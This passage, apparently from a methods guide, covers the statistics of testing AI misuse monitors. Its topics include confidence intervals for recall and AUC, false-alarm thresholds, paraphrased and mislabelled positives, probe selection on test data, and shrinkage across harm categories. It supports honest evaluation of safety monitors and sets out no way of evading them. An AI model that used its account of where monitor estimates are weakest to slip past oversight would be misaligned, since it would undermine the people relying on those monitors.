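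That figure looks less severe than Anglin's because it averages over all success rates, including those near 0.5, where the normal approximation works best. Developers mostly want monitors with high recall, so Anglin's results for 0.90 and 0.95 are more relevant to them. Bowyer and colleagues also found faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, where some models' normal intervals extended outside the range from 0 to 1 and others had zero width. With 20 positives, the normal interval's upper limit exceeds 1 whenever a monitor detects 17, 18 or 19 of them.

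Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every recall from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They agree that normal intervals are fine for large samples, but argue that nobody can tell in advance how large is large enough, and that the intervals they recommend are just as easy to compute and no worse when data are plentiful. After $x$ detections in $n$ positives, the Bayesian interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile of Beta($x+1$, $n-x+1$). For 5 detections in 5 positives, it runs from 0.54 to 0.996.

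They advise against Clopper–Pearson because its intervals are wider than necessary on average, while Anglin considers it a reasonable choice. For a category with very few positives, the extra width seems worth accepting. A developer who claims that a monitor catches at least a given share of biological requests needs the lower limit to hold, and only Clopper–Pearson guarantees its stated coverage whatever the true recall is. With 20 or more positives, the two methods give similar enough intervals that either will do.

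### The threshold is also an estimate

The binomial intervals describe recall at a fixed score threshold, such as 0.83. A claim about recall at a 1% false-alarm rate also depends on whether that threshold flags 1% of negatives, which the tester has to estimate from a limited sample of them.

Suppose the tester sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score among 1,000 negatives, so that ten exceed it. If there are no ties, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(11, 990) distribution, however the scores are distributed. The next table gives the central 95% of this distribution for different numbers of negatives. The last column gives the corresponding recall for the monitor with an AUC of 0.91 and equal spread, whose recall is 33% at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%.

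| Negatives | Number above the threshold | True false-alarm rate | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.24%–5.4% | 18%–62% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.55%–1.8% | 26%–42% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.82%–1.2% | 31%–36% |

With 80 cyber positives, a recall of 33% has an interval of roughly ±10 points from sampling error alone. Setting the threshold from 1,000 negatives adds nearly as much uncertainty. More negatives would therefore make the recall estimate more precise, although they do little for the precision of the AUC. Categories that use the same threshold also share its error, so averaging recall over the eight categories would not remove it.

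A test set needs at least 100 negatives for a 1% threshold, because with fewer, a single negative above the threshold makes the false-alarm rate more than 1%. Bajwa and Poesio follow this rule in their tables, marking recall at 1% as not available for smaller test sets such as AI Liar, which has 27 honest examples. A tester could place the threshold above all 27, but the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the true false-alarm rate would then be 13%. Even 100 negatives is only a minimum, as the first row of the table shows. For a rate of 0.05%, the minimum is 2,000 negatives, twice as many as the invented data set contains.

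The simplest remedy is to report both the recall and the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, each with its own interval and each measured on examples not used to choose that threshold.

Measuring the false-alarm rate on new data also reveals changes that the beta distribution does not cover. Alfano and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed after validation. The 5% setting flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations in the main test set, which chance could easily explain. The 1% setting flagged 2.00% of harmless security requests but only 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions, a twentyfold difference that comes mainly from the kind of negative.

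Such shifts can make recall figures misleading, because the monitors being compared can have very different false-alarm rates. On the cyber requests, the probe detected 68% of harmful requests at the 1% setting, and the text monitor Kimi K3 detected 58%. But the probe also flagged 2.00% of the harmless requests, while Kimi K3 flagged only 0.13%.

### When there are no false alarms

Alfano and colleagues ran their monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. One text monitor, GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged none of them at either setting. The bootstrap standard error was therefore zero, but Alfano and colleagues warn that this does not mean zero risk. They give the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval instead. With no events in $n$ trials, Wilson's upper limit simplifies to

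$$\frac{3.84}{n+3.84}$$

which is 0.12% for 3,217 sessions.

This is good evidence that the monitor rarely interrupts ordinary coding. At the upper limit, it would flag 0.12% of such sessions. The evidence is not enough to show a rate as low as the 0.05% of Anthropic's production system, which would take about 7,700 sessions without a flag. It is also weak evidence about other kinds of conversations, such as those between security engineers.

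The sessions also cannot separate monitors that hardly ever raise false alarms. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged three sessions, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.03% to 0.27% for its false-alarm rate. Chance could produce a difference of three flagged sessions against none. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 18 against none, which is a clear difference.

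## Related examples, wrong labels and tuning on the test set

The intervals for the AUC and for recall assume that the positives are independent, that they are all really harmful, and that nobody used them to choose the monitor. Any of these assumptions can fail even when the positives are a fair sample of the category, and ten positives may then provide only as much information as far fewer would if the assumptions held.

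### Paraphrases, turns and variants

Suppose a tester writes eight harassment requests and has a language model write five versions of each. The test set now has 40 positives, but a monitor that misses one version of a request will probably miss the other four. Several turns from one conversation, or several attempts by one attacker, cause the same problem.

The similarity within groups, ρ, is the share of the variance in placement values that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if two versions of one seed are no more alike than versions of different seeds, and 1 if all versions of a seed have the same placement value. With $g$ positives in each group, the variance of the AUC that comes from the positives grows by a factor of

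$$1+(g-1)\rho$$

because each positive is correlated with the $g-1$ others in its group. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of positives by it gives the effective number of positives:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(g-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for the 40 harassment positives is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so they count as about 13 independent positives. Writing more versions of each seed barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of seeds divided by ρ. A hundred versions of each seed would make 800 positives, which would still count as fewer than 16.

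Uneven groups lower the effective number of positives further. If one seed supplies 33 of the 40 positives and the other seven supply one each, the average group size is still five, but the effective number is only about 3. The exact formula replaces $g$ with the average size of the group that a randomly chosen positive belongs to, which is 27.4 here.

Suppose the monitor ranks all 40 positives above every negative. If we treat the positives as independent, the lower limit for the AUC is 0.91. Keeping only one version of each seed leaves eight independent positives and reduces the lower limit to 0.63, which is valid for any value of ρ.

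Telling a language model to write varied examples doesn't guarantee variety. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails for training, with instructions to make each one unique and different in structure. Their program rejected exact duplicates, but they still found some very similar emails when they read the results.

### What ignoring the groups costs

Anglin simulated a classifier whose recall averaged 0.90 across authors, with a standard deviation of 0.10, which makes ρ about 0.11. With 5 to 50 authors and about 30 texts from each, a 95% interval that treated the texts as independent contained the true recall only about 65% of the time. This is because the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.11 = 4.2, so the intervals were about half as wide as they needed to be. With three texts per author, the design effect is only 1.2, and an ordinary bootstrap interval still contained the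 true recall about 92% of the time.

Anglin's correction first replaces the number of texts with the effective number. It then multiplies that number by $(1.96/t)^2$ to allow for the small number of groups, where $t$ is the multiplier from the t distribution with degrees of freedom one less than the number of groups. With eight seeds, $t$ is 2.36, so the 40 harassment positives now count as about 9. If the monitor detects 36 of the 40, Wilson's interval for recall widens from 0.77–0.96 to 0.58–0.98. In the simulations with 20 authors and 30 texts per author, the first step alone raised the coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval to 93.0%, and both steps together raised it to 94.7%.

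The correction needs a value for ρ, and eight groups give only a rough estimate of it. A simpler choice is to use the number of groups as the sample size, which is the most cautious assumption for equally sized groups. For 36 detections out of 40, this gives an interval of 0.56 to 0.98, almost the same as the corrected one.

Groups matter less when the tester samples individual texts rather than groups. Anglin also drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole simulated population, and the unadjusted intervals then had a coverage of about 95%. Likewise, a random sample of harmful requests from live traffic can support an ordinary interval for that traffic, even if some users appear twice. That interval may not apply to new users, especially if one user wrote half of the requests.

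### Resampling whole groups

A group bootstrap draws groups with replacement and keeps every example in each group it draws. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a benchmark of defences against AI-written social engineering, has 20 families of scenarios. Each of its 10,000 resamples draws 20 families and keeps all the variants of each.

Alfano and colleagues did this on a larger scale at Reflection AI. Their test conversations fall into 3,619 groups of related conversations, and they resampled whole groups 2,000 times. At their stricter threshold, the probe detected 65.0% of harmful passages, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Treating the 25,004 harmful passages as independent would have given a standard error of 0.3 points, while about 700 independent passages would give 1.8. At the looser threshold, recall was 93.1% with a standard error of 0.5 points, equivalent to about 2,600 independent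 passages. The effective sample size therefore depends on the metric as well as the data.

Their resampling kept the probes, thresholds and labels fixed, so the standard errors leave out any uncertainty from training and calibration. The standard errors also don't account for similarities between conversations that are in different groups in the source data.

Group bootstraps are unreliable when there are few groups. With three groups of equal size, a resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of drawing the lowest-scoring group all three times. Since this is more than 2.5%, the 95% percentile interval runs from the lowest group average to the highest. All three averages fall on the same side of the true value at least a quarter of the time, so coverage is at most 75%. With four groups, coverage is at most 87.5%.

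*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models learn during training, ran into this limit because its test prompts came from only three or four sentence templates. Its main intervals are computed by resampling templates, and then items within them, 10,000 times, but three templates allow only ten distinct selections. The study therefore reports both these stricter intervals and ones that ignore the templates.

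Other kinds of resampling have similar limits. One alternative keeps every group and randomly flips the signs of its deviations. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, notes that $G$ groups allow only $2^G$ such samples, or eight for three groups. Forty groups may still be too few for some methods. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026), a bootstrap based on normal random weights was meant to cover ten quantities jointly 95% of the time, but with 40 groups it did so only 90.6% to 93.5% of the time.

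In Anglin's simulations with 30 texts per author, the group bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and it stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 authors. Anglin raised coverage by resampling the texts within each chosen author as well as the authors, and by adding an invented author with one detected text and one missed text. With 20 authors, the invented author alone gave 91.7% coverage, and both changes together gave 94.7%. With only about three texts per author, resampling at both levels made the intervals wider than necessary, and Anglin recommends resampling whole authors and adding the invented one.

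Grouped standard errors don't avoid the problem. The formula multiplies the deviations from the mean for each pair of examples in the same group and adds up the products. With only one group, the deviations cancel and the standard error falls almost to zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that both the ordinary normal interval and the grouped one had the wrong coverage on small grouped data sets. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage.

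### One or two wrong labels

Suppose a monitor has a true AUC of 1, but one of the ten positives in its test set is actually harmless. The measured AUC then depends on where that mislabeled example ranks.

| Wrong labels among ten positives | Ranked below all negatives | Ranked like an average negative | Ranked above all negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

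In general, if a share $e$ of the positives are really harmless and rank like ordinary negatives, the measured AUC centres on

$$(1-e)A+\frac{e}{2}$$

where $A$ is the true AUC. Collecting more positives with the same error rate does not bring the estimate closer to $A$.

Labelling errors can also raise the measured AUC. Annotators are most likely to mislabel harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the monitor may make the same mistake. If eight correctly labelled positives have an average placement value of 0.75 and two mislabelled security questions each have 0.98, the measured AUC is 0.80 instead of 0.75.

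Ten positives take little effort to reread, so the person checking the labels should read all of them, without seeing the monitor's scores. Rereading only the lowest-ranked ones biases the estimate, because it removes the label errors that lower the monitor's measured performance and keeps the ones that raise it.

Harmful examples mislabeled as negatives hardly affect the AUC, but they can greatly reduce recall at a strict threshold. If 20 of the 1,000 negatives in the invented data set were really harmful, a perfect monitor's AUC would fall only to 0.99. A threshold set to flag ten of the 1,000 negatives would fall among the scores of those 20 harmful examples, and recall would drop from 100% to about 52%.

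Alfano and colleagues saw signs of such errors. At the looser threshold, their probe flagged 21.0% of the passages labelled harmless in conversations that also contained harmful ones, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. They read some of the flagged passages, and many seemed harmful. They left the labels and results unchanged, which avoids correcting only the errors that count against the probe.

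### Labels from another model

Language models now supply many of the labels. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested probes for three concepts. GPT-4o labeled the examples of high-stakes situations. For harmful replies and instruction following, two language models both had to agree with each example's intended label, and Checkervarty checked 30–40% of those examples by hand.

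Requiring agreement removes errors that the two models make independently, but not those they share. Suppose both models judge a conversation by the user's request when the policy concerns the reply. They would then label every refusal of a harmful request as a harmful reply. In a category where most harmful requests are refused, most of the positives could be mislabeled.

An overall error rate can hide label errors concentrated in one category. If all 12 drugs positives in the invented data set were wrong and the other 338 were right, 97% of the positive labels would be correct. A random check of 50 positives would include fewer than two from the drugs category, on average. Checking a few labels in every category would be much more likely to reveal the problem.

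Mishra and colleagues audited their automatic rule for labelling replies, which counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list and as an answer otherwise. Of 135 replies to harmful requests that the rule counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. The errors were worse for some models than for others. OLMoE-1B-7B often began by saying "As an AI" and then complied, while Qwen2.5-3B refused by changing the subject. Mishra and colleagues excluded both models from the medians in their comparison of models.

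When the same judge labels the training data and the test data, as in Alfano and colleagues' study, a probe can learn the judge's mistakes and score well for repeating them. Only labels from another source, preferably human experts, can reveal these mistakes.

### Picking the best of many probes

Someone building a probe has to choose a layer, a type of probe and a way to combine the tokens. With 32 layers and three ways to combine tokens, there are 96 candidates for each type of probe. If the tester scores them all on the same ten positives and reports the best score, that score is probably partly due to luck.

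To see how much, suppose every candidate probe has a true AUC of exactly 0.90. Eighty percent of the category's requests are plain, and every probe ranks them above all the negatives. The other 20% are disguised, and each probe is equally likely to rank such a request above all the negatives or below all of them, independently of the other probes. We can then calculate the results for ten positives exactly.

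| Probes tried | Average AUC of the best | Chance that the best scores 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.969 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.985 | 86% |
| 50 | 0.999 | 99% |

The best of ten probes appears nearly perfect, although it is no better than the rest. This overestimate shrinks with more positives, and with 100 the best probe's measured AUC would average about 0.93. It also shrinks if the probes make similar mistakes, as probes from neighbouring layers often do.

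An interval calculated afterwards from the winner's scores ignores the search. For one probe chosen in advance, perfect separation of ten positives puts the lower limit for the AUC at 0.69. If the tester tried $K$ probes, the chance that at least one of them separates the positives perfectly by luck is up to $K$ times as large, so the limit becomes

$$\left(\frac{0.025}{K}\right)^{1/n}$$

This is 0.55 for the best of ten probes and 0.47 for the best of 50.

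*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing a probe's layer on the test data inflates its score, using probes on models of brain recordings. It compared this with choosing the layer on separate validation data, in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Using validation data lowered the best layer's reported score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case. In nine of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer beat the final one only when the layer was chosen on the test data.

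It is easy to select on test data without noticing. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained one probe per layer on each of several data sets, then selected the best probe for each data set by its AUC on one evaluation set. The selected probes' scores on that evaluation set are therefore optimistic, but the probes were then tested further. Alfano and colleagues tried 648 configurations, but the size of the search does not bias their test results because they selected on validation data and kept related conversations on the same side of the split.

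### Cross-validation with few positives

Bajwa and Poesio chose among 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They did not use their evaluation sets to make this choice, so it could not bias the results on those sets.

With only ten positives, a tester may want to use cross-validation both to choose the probe and to report its score. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that the best cross-validated score is then optimistic, because it still benefits from luck, as it would on a single test set. Nested cross-validation instead chooses the settings with an inner round of cross-validation within each training portion, then tests the result on the outer portion held out from that choice.

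With ten positives and five outer parts, each outer test has two positives, leaving eight for selection in the inner round. The five selections may well differ, so the final score describes the selection procedure rather than any one probe. That score still averages only ten placement values. In its review of earlier work, *RobustModelMaker* (2026) notes that nested cross-validation removes the optimism but increases variance. The optimism is largest when the sample is small and the search is wide.

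Searching only a few settings may inflate the score only slightly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes language models for whether their answers are correct, compared nested cross-validation over ten settings with ordinary cross-validation at one fixed setting. The nested AUC was 0.905 and the ordinary AUC was 0.910 for one model, and they were 0.788 and 0.761 for another. These differences are smaller than the reported spreads of about 0.04 to 0.05, so inflation of 0.02 or 0.03 could have gone unnoticed. The comparison was also a mild test because the ordinary score did not come from the best of the ten settings.

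Nested cross-validation cannot correct wrong labels. It also fails if two versions of one seed end up on opposite sides of an outer split, because the probe is then tested on a request nearly identical to one it was trained on.

### Setting no positives aside

Tyagi and Heimersheim avoided the problem in their main experiments by not tuning. They reasoned that a developer with a handful of confirmed cases could not spare any for validation. They used one layer for each model and one fixed configuration for each type of probe. For Gemma-2-9b, they used the layer that earlier research had found best for similar probes.

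Tyagi and Heimersheim also ran a version with tuning, in which cross-validation chose how strongly to penalise large weights. The tuning examples came from a separate pool and were not included in the number of positives shown in the charts, so a result labelled "three positives" in that version used more than three. They present this version as a stand-in for an expert who studies the few known cases and picks good settings by hand.

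Their headline gain is an average over the five probe types with the highest AUCs, which is a milder form of selection. But they compare each type with itself under two training schemes, over ten random seeds, so luck in picking the five probably explains little of the gain.

Fixing the settings in advance works well for a harm category with few examples. In the invented data set, a developer could choose the layer and probe type using separate examples of fraud, cyber misuse and self-harm, which are easier to collect, and then score the five biological positives once. The chosen layer might not be the best one for biological harm, but the score would be for the monitor the developer plans to use, and all five positives could be used for the test.

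## Shrinking category estimates towards a common value

The monitor scored five biological positives and 345 positives from other categories. We can use the results from the other categories to help estimate how well it detects biological harm if it is about equally good at every category, but they are of very little use if it isn't.

Shrinkage moves each category's estimate part of the way towards a common value, and moves it further when the category has less data. It is a compromise between assuming that the monitor is equally good at detecting all eight categories and assuming that the categories have nothing in common. Under the first assumption, the pooled AUC of 0.916 would be reported for every category. Its standard error is only about 0.01, but it would be wrong for any category that differs from the rest. The second assumption leads to eight separate AUCs, which are correct on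 average but very noisy in the small categories.

### How far to move an estimate

Suppose the true AUCs of the categories vary around a common mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, the between-category variance. The observed AUC of category $i$, written $\hat A_i$, varies around that category's true AUC with sampling variance $s_i^2$. If we give the observed AUC a weight of $w$ and the common mean the rest, the estimate is

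$$w\hat A_i+(1-w)\mu$$

Its error has two sources. Sampling error contributes $w^2s_i^2$ to the expected squared error. Moving the estimate towards a mean that is not the category's own true value contributes $(1-w)^2\tau^2$, averaged over categories. A larger weight increases the first term and reduces the second, and their sum is smallest when

$$w_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}$$

If the categories are all alike, $\tau^2$ is zero and every category gets the common mean. If they differ far more than sampling error could explain, the weight is close to 1 and the estimates hardly change.

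At the best weight, the expected squared error is $w_is_i^2$, compared with $s_i^2$ for the category's own AUC. A weight of 0.2 therefore cuts the expected squared error by 80%, if the values of $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ are right.

### James–Stein, empirical Bayes and Fay–Herriot

Statisticians arrived at this formula by several routes. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein published an estimator for several quantities measured with equal, known sampling variance $s^2$ and normal errors. The version that shrinks $k$ estimates towards their average $\bar A$ uses the weight

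$$w=1-\frac{(k-3)s^2}{\sum(\hat A_i-\bar A)^2}$$

Shrinkage gives each quantity's own estimate more weight when the estimates are more spread out than sampling error alone would make them. With four or more quantities, shrinkage has a lower total expected squared error than separate estimates, whatever the true values are.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used shrinkage to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the season from their averages after 45 turns at bat each. The formula gave each player's own record a weight of only 0.209. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that gives every player the same sampling variance, and it brought the estimate closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

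They also showed that the same estimator follows from an empirical Bayes argument. If the true values come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the weighted compromise is the expected true value given the observed one. Empirical Bayes estimates $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ from the data instead of choosing them beforehand, as a Bayesian would. This version also allows unequal sampling variances, which are needed when one category has 120 positives and another has five.

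The Fay–Herriot model, published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places, shrinks each estimate towards a regression prediction instead of a single mean. As Kawano and colleagues write it, with the notation changed to match, the estimate is

$$w_i\hat A_i+(1-w_i)\,x_i^{\top}\beta$$

where $x_i$ lists features of the category and $\beta$ holds their coefficients. The variance $\tau^2$ in the weight is now the variance that remains after the regression. For a monitor, a useful feature might be the AUC of a text monitor on the same category, or the number of examples of that category in the training data. If the feature predicts the AUC well, a small category moves towards a value suited to it and not towards the average of fraud, self-harm and the rest. With eight categories, there is hardly enough data to fit more than one feature.

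### The eight categories after shrinkage

To apply the formula to the invented data set, we need each category's sampling variance. All eight categories use the same 1,000 negatives, so error from the negatives moves their AUCs in roughly the same way and adds little to the differences between them. We therefore count only the error from the positives. At the pooled AUC of 0.916, the formula for unlimited negatives gives $s_i^2=0.0368/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of positives in category $i$.

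Cochran's Q measures whether the AUCs differ more than sampling error would explain. It adds up the squared deviations from the pooled AUC, each divided by its sampling variance:

$$Q=\sum_i\frac{(\hat A_i-0.916)^2}{s_i^2}=\frac{\sum_i n_i(\hat A_i-0.916)^2}{0.0368}=\frac{0.467}{0.0368}=12.7$$

If all eight true AUCs were the same, Q would average 7, its degrees of freedom (the number of categories minus one), and would reach 12.7 about 8% of the time. The data are therefore only weak evidence that the categories differ.

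The excess over 7 provides an estimate of the between-category variance:

$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{\sum_i n_i(\hat A_i-0.916)^2-7\times0.0368}{350-\sum_i n_i^2/350}=\frac{0.209}{272.7}=0.00077$$

so $\tau$ is about 0.028. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use the same estimator and set it to zero if the top line is negative.

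Because 0.0368/0.00077 is about 48, the weight on a category's own AUC simplifies to

$$w_i=\frac{n_i}{n_i+48}$$

A category needs 48 positives before its own AUC gets as much weight as the common mean. If some positives are paraphrases of each other, $n_i$ should be the effective number of positives.

The common mean weights each category by $1/(\tau^2+s_i^2)$. It is 0.9115, slightly below the pooled AUC, because this weighting gives small categories more weight than weighting all positives equally. For weapons, the shrunken AUC is 0.29 × 0.84 + 0.71 × 0.9115 = 0.891.

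| Harm category | Positives | Observed AUC | Weight on own AUC | Shrunken AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 120 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.925 |
| Cyber misuse | 80 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.911 |
| Self-harm | 60 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.933 |
| Harassment | 45 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.896 |
| Weapons | 20 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.891 |
| Drugs | 12 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.923 |
| Trafficking | 8 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.894 |
| Biological | 5 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.920 |

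Shrinking narrows the range of AUCs from 0.79–1.00 to 0.891–0.933. Biological harm drops from first place to fourth. Trafficking rises from 0.79 to 0.894, which leaves weapons as the lowest category at 0.891. Trafficking moves further because it has fewer than half as many positives as weapons. The two differ by only 0.003 after shrinking, so their new order is no more reliable than the old one.

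### Why the sampling variances come from the pooled AUC

Computing each category's sampling variance from its own AUC would give biological harm a variance of zero. Its observed AUC would then get a weight of 1, so the category with the least data would be the only one whose estimate didn't move. It would also be impossible to compute the common mean, because calculating its weights would start with a division by zero.

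Less extreme scores cause a milder version of the same problem. If each category's variance were computed from its own AUC, with the same $\tau$, drugs would get a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.20, while trafficking would get 0.08 instead of 0.14. Scores that were high by chance would be shrunk less and scores that were low by chance would be shrunk more, both of which make the monitor look better.

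Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from small samples. When the sampled answers for a task type were all right or all wrong, its estimated variance was zero, and they left that task type out of the results for that sample. This excluded 0.6 task types per sample on average. Leaving out a category is acceptable in a comparison of methods but not in a safety report, because a perfect score from five positives is one of the results that most needs shrinking.

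Herlihy and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that every group has the same underlying variance, so the variance of a group's estimate is that shared value divided by the group's size. The 0.0368/$n$ in the running example has the same form. They also used this assumption to compute normal intervals without shrinkage, and the coverage of those intervals closely matched the stated confidence level. Intervals based on each group's own variance, or on a bootstrap within the group, contained the true value too rarely.

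The logit scale does not work for shrinkage here, because biological harm has an observed AUC of 1, and the logit of 1 is infinite. A small correction would make it finite, but the answer would depend on the correction. Adding half a win and half a loss to the 5,000 pairs gives biological harm a logit of 9.2, while adding them to the five positives gives 2.4. The logit of the common mean is 2.3, so the first correction puts the category far above average and the second puts it close to average. The AUC scale needs no correction for an observed value of 1. The normal model on that scale allows values above 1, but with a mean of 0.912 and a $\tau$ of 0.028 this hardly matters for the estimates themselves.

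### Tests on AI evaluations

Two studies from 2024 applied these methods to evaluating AI systems by subgroup. Herlihy and colleagues used data on about 74,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes and a model that predicted which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They drew samples of 5,000 admissions, split each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender, and compared the estimates for each group with the values in the full data. A quarter of the groups had fewer than ten patients in the sample.

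Across 20 such samples, James–Stein, empirical Bayes and their own penalised regression performed about equally well, and all three were much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. AUC was one of the six metrics, which makes this the closest of the studies to the problem of harm categories. A separate test found no detectable variation in AUC between the groups. It also found none in the false-negative rate, which Herlihy and colleagues attribute to small samples and warn against reading as proof of equal performance.

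*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) estimates the accuracy of language models on individual topics within larger question sets. Its empirical Bayes estimator combines a topic's own accuracy with a regression prediction, as the Fay–Herriot model does, but allows any kind of regression. On multiple-choice questions, the estimator's mean squared error was about 30% lower than from estimating each topic separately and about 20% lower than from using the regression alone.

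Shrinkage helped more when topics had fewer questions. It typically reduced squared error by 19% when every topic had ten questions and by 14% when every topic had 50. On one set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests whose topics mostly have plenty of questions, shrinkage increased the mean squared error to 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for separate estimates.

In September 2026, Kawano and colleagues separated the effect of pooling from the effect of extra information. They used a benchmark of 9,324 questions for which all the answers from Microsoft's phi-4 model had already been graded, so they knew the model's true accuracy on all 34 task types. They then drew 100 samples of about 27 questions per task type and tried to recover those accuracies from the samples.

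| Estimator | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each task type separately | 8.19 |
| Shrunk towards a common mean | 8.04 |
| Shrunk towards a regression on past difficulty | 6.75 |
| The same, after also correcting each estimate for the difficulty of the sampled questions | 6.06 |
| The same, with related task types sharing more information | 5.94 |

Pooling alone barely helped, as the formula predicts when the true values differ a lot compared with the sampling error. They may well differ that much between mathematics problems and tests of following instructions. Most of the improvement came from past difficulty, the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

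Other auxiliary data helped less, and how much less would have been hard to predict. Kawano and colleagues also tried the answers of two earlier models, one specialised in mathematics and one a small general model. The two were about equally good at predicting whether phi-4 would answer a given question correctly. But as the feature in a Fay–Herriot regression, the general model's answers reduced the error to 7.24 points and the mathematics model's only to 7.76, because the mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions. Similarly, a text monitor that agrees with human labels on most conversations could be a poor guide to which harm categories are hard for a probe.

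Kawano and colleagues' second test used satisfaction ratings from the PRISM conversations for 63 combinations of language model and conversation type. Shrinkage using a language model's predicted ratings and conversation features such as response length reduced the typical error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. For the quarter of combinations with the least precise estimates, the intervals narrowed from an average of 15 points to 7. Letting related combinations share more information made the estimates worse here, although it had helped on the benchmark. They therefore recommend choosing among the versions by cross-validation, with a correction for noise in the held-out estimates. Without the correction, cross-validation overstated the chosen estimator's error fourfold.

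Except for the AUC results of Herlihy and colleagues, these tests mostly concern means and proportions, such as average satisfaction or accuracy. The AUC is also a mean, of the positives' placement values, so the same reasoning applies if $n$ is the number of positives. But no category in the benchmark test was as small as five, and most subgroups in the main experiments of Fogliato and colleagues were also larger than that.

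*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) applies shrinkage to AUCs more directly. It compares two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using an index based largely on the difference between their AUCs in each of 158 patient subgroups. As a secondary method, Adu Bonsu shrinks the estimates for small subgroups towards the pooled estimate for the same kind of subgroup, such as all age groups. In simulations without shrinkage, the index's 95% intervals had 91.4% coverage with ten patients and about 95% with 100 or more. Adu Bonsu cites the lower coverage as a reason to use shrinkage, but the main results don't use it, so the study doesn't test whether shrinkage reduces error.

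### When a category really is weak

If the monitor's true AUC on trafficking is 0.79, as observed, shrinkage replaces a correct estimate with 0.894. A reader of the table would then see nothing unusual about trafficking, the category that most needs attention.

Shrinkage pulled the estimate too far for one of the baseball players, Roberto Clemente. He hit .400 in his first 45 turns at bat, and other seasons had already shown that he was exceptionally good. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to .290, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Efron and Morris point out that the James–Stein guarantee covers only the total error across players. With 18 players, the expected squared error for any one of them can be up to 4.6 times as large as without shrinkage.

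*Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) found the same trade-off in simulated drug trials with 1,000 patients and 25 subgroups. Shrinkage substantially lowered the overall squared error in all six scenarios, even when some subgroups truly responded differently, but it biased the estimates for those subgroups. Even using the overall result for every subgroup did better than estimating each one separately, except in one scenario with large differences between subgroups.

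The case for shrinkage is that nobody knows in advance which category is the exception. An observed AUC of 0.79 from eight positives could mean that the monitor is weak on that category or that the sample was unlucky. If $\tau$ is really 0.028, bad luck is much more likely, because a true AUC of 0.79 would be more than four times $\tau$ below the common mean. More data would also correct the mistake of shrinking a category that really is an exception. If 80 trafficking positives gave an AUC of 0.79, the weight would be 0.62 and the shrunken AUC would be about 0.84.

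One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate, as Efron and Morris do with "limited translation" estimators. One version brings Clemente's estimate to .351 and lowers the worst-case error for a single player from 4.6 to 1.5 times the unshrunken error. It raises total squared error from 5.0 to 5.8, which is still only a third of the 17.56 without shrinkage. In the running example, shrinkage moves the trafficking estimate by about 1.5 times its standard error, almost as far as it moved Clemente's. A limit of one standard error would stop trafficking at 0.86 and weapons at 0.88, so trafficking would be the lowest again.

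Wolbers and colleagues instead use the horseshoe prior, a distribution of true differences with a tall spike at zero and very long tails. It shrinks small differences strongly and leaves large, well-supported ones almost unchanged. It would probably not protect the trafficking estimate from shrinkage, though, because the observed AUC for trafficking is only 1.8 standard errors below the common mean.

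Squared error is also a questionable measure for a safety test, because it treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike. Wrongly clearing a weak category lets harmful requests through, which is worse than the extra labelling that follows from wrongly suspecting a normal one. The observed 0.79 is therefore a good reason to collect more trafficking positives, even if 0.894 is the better guess at the true AUC.

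### Whether rare categories are harder

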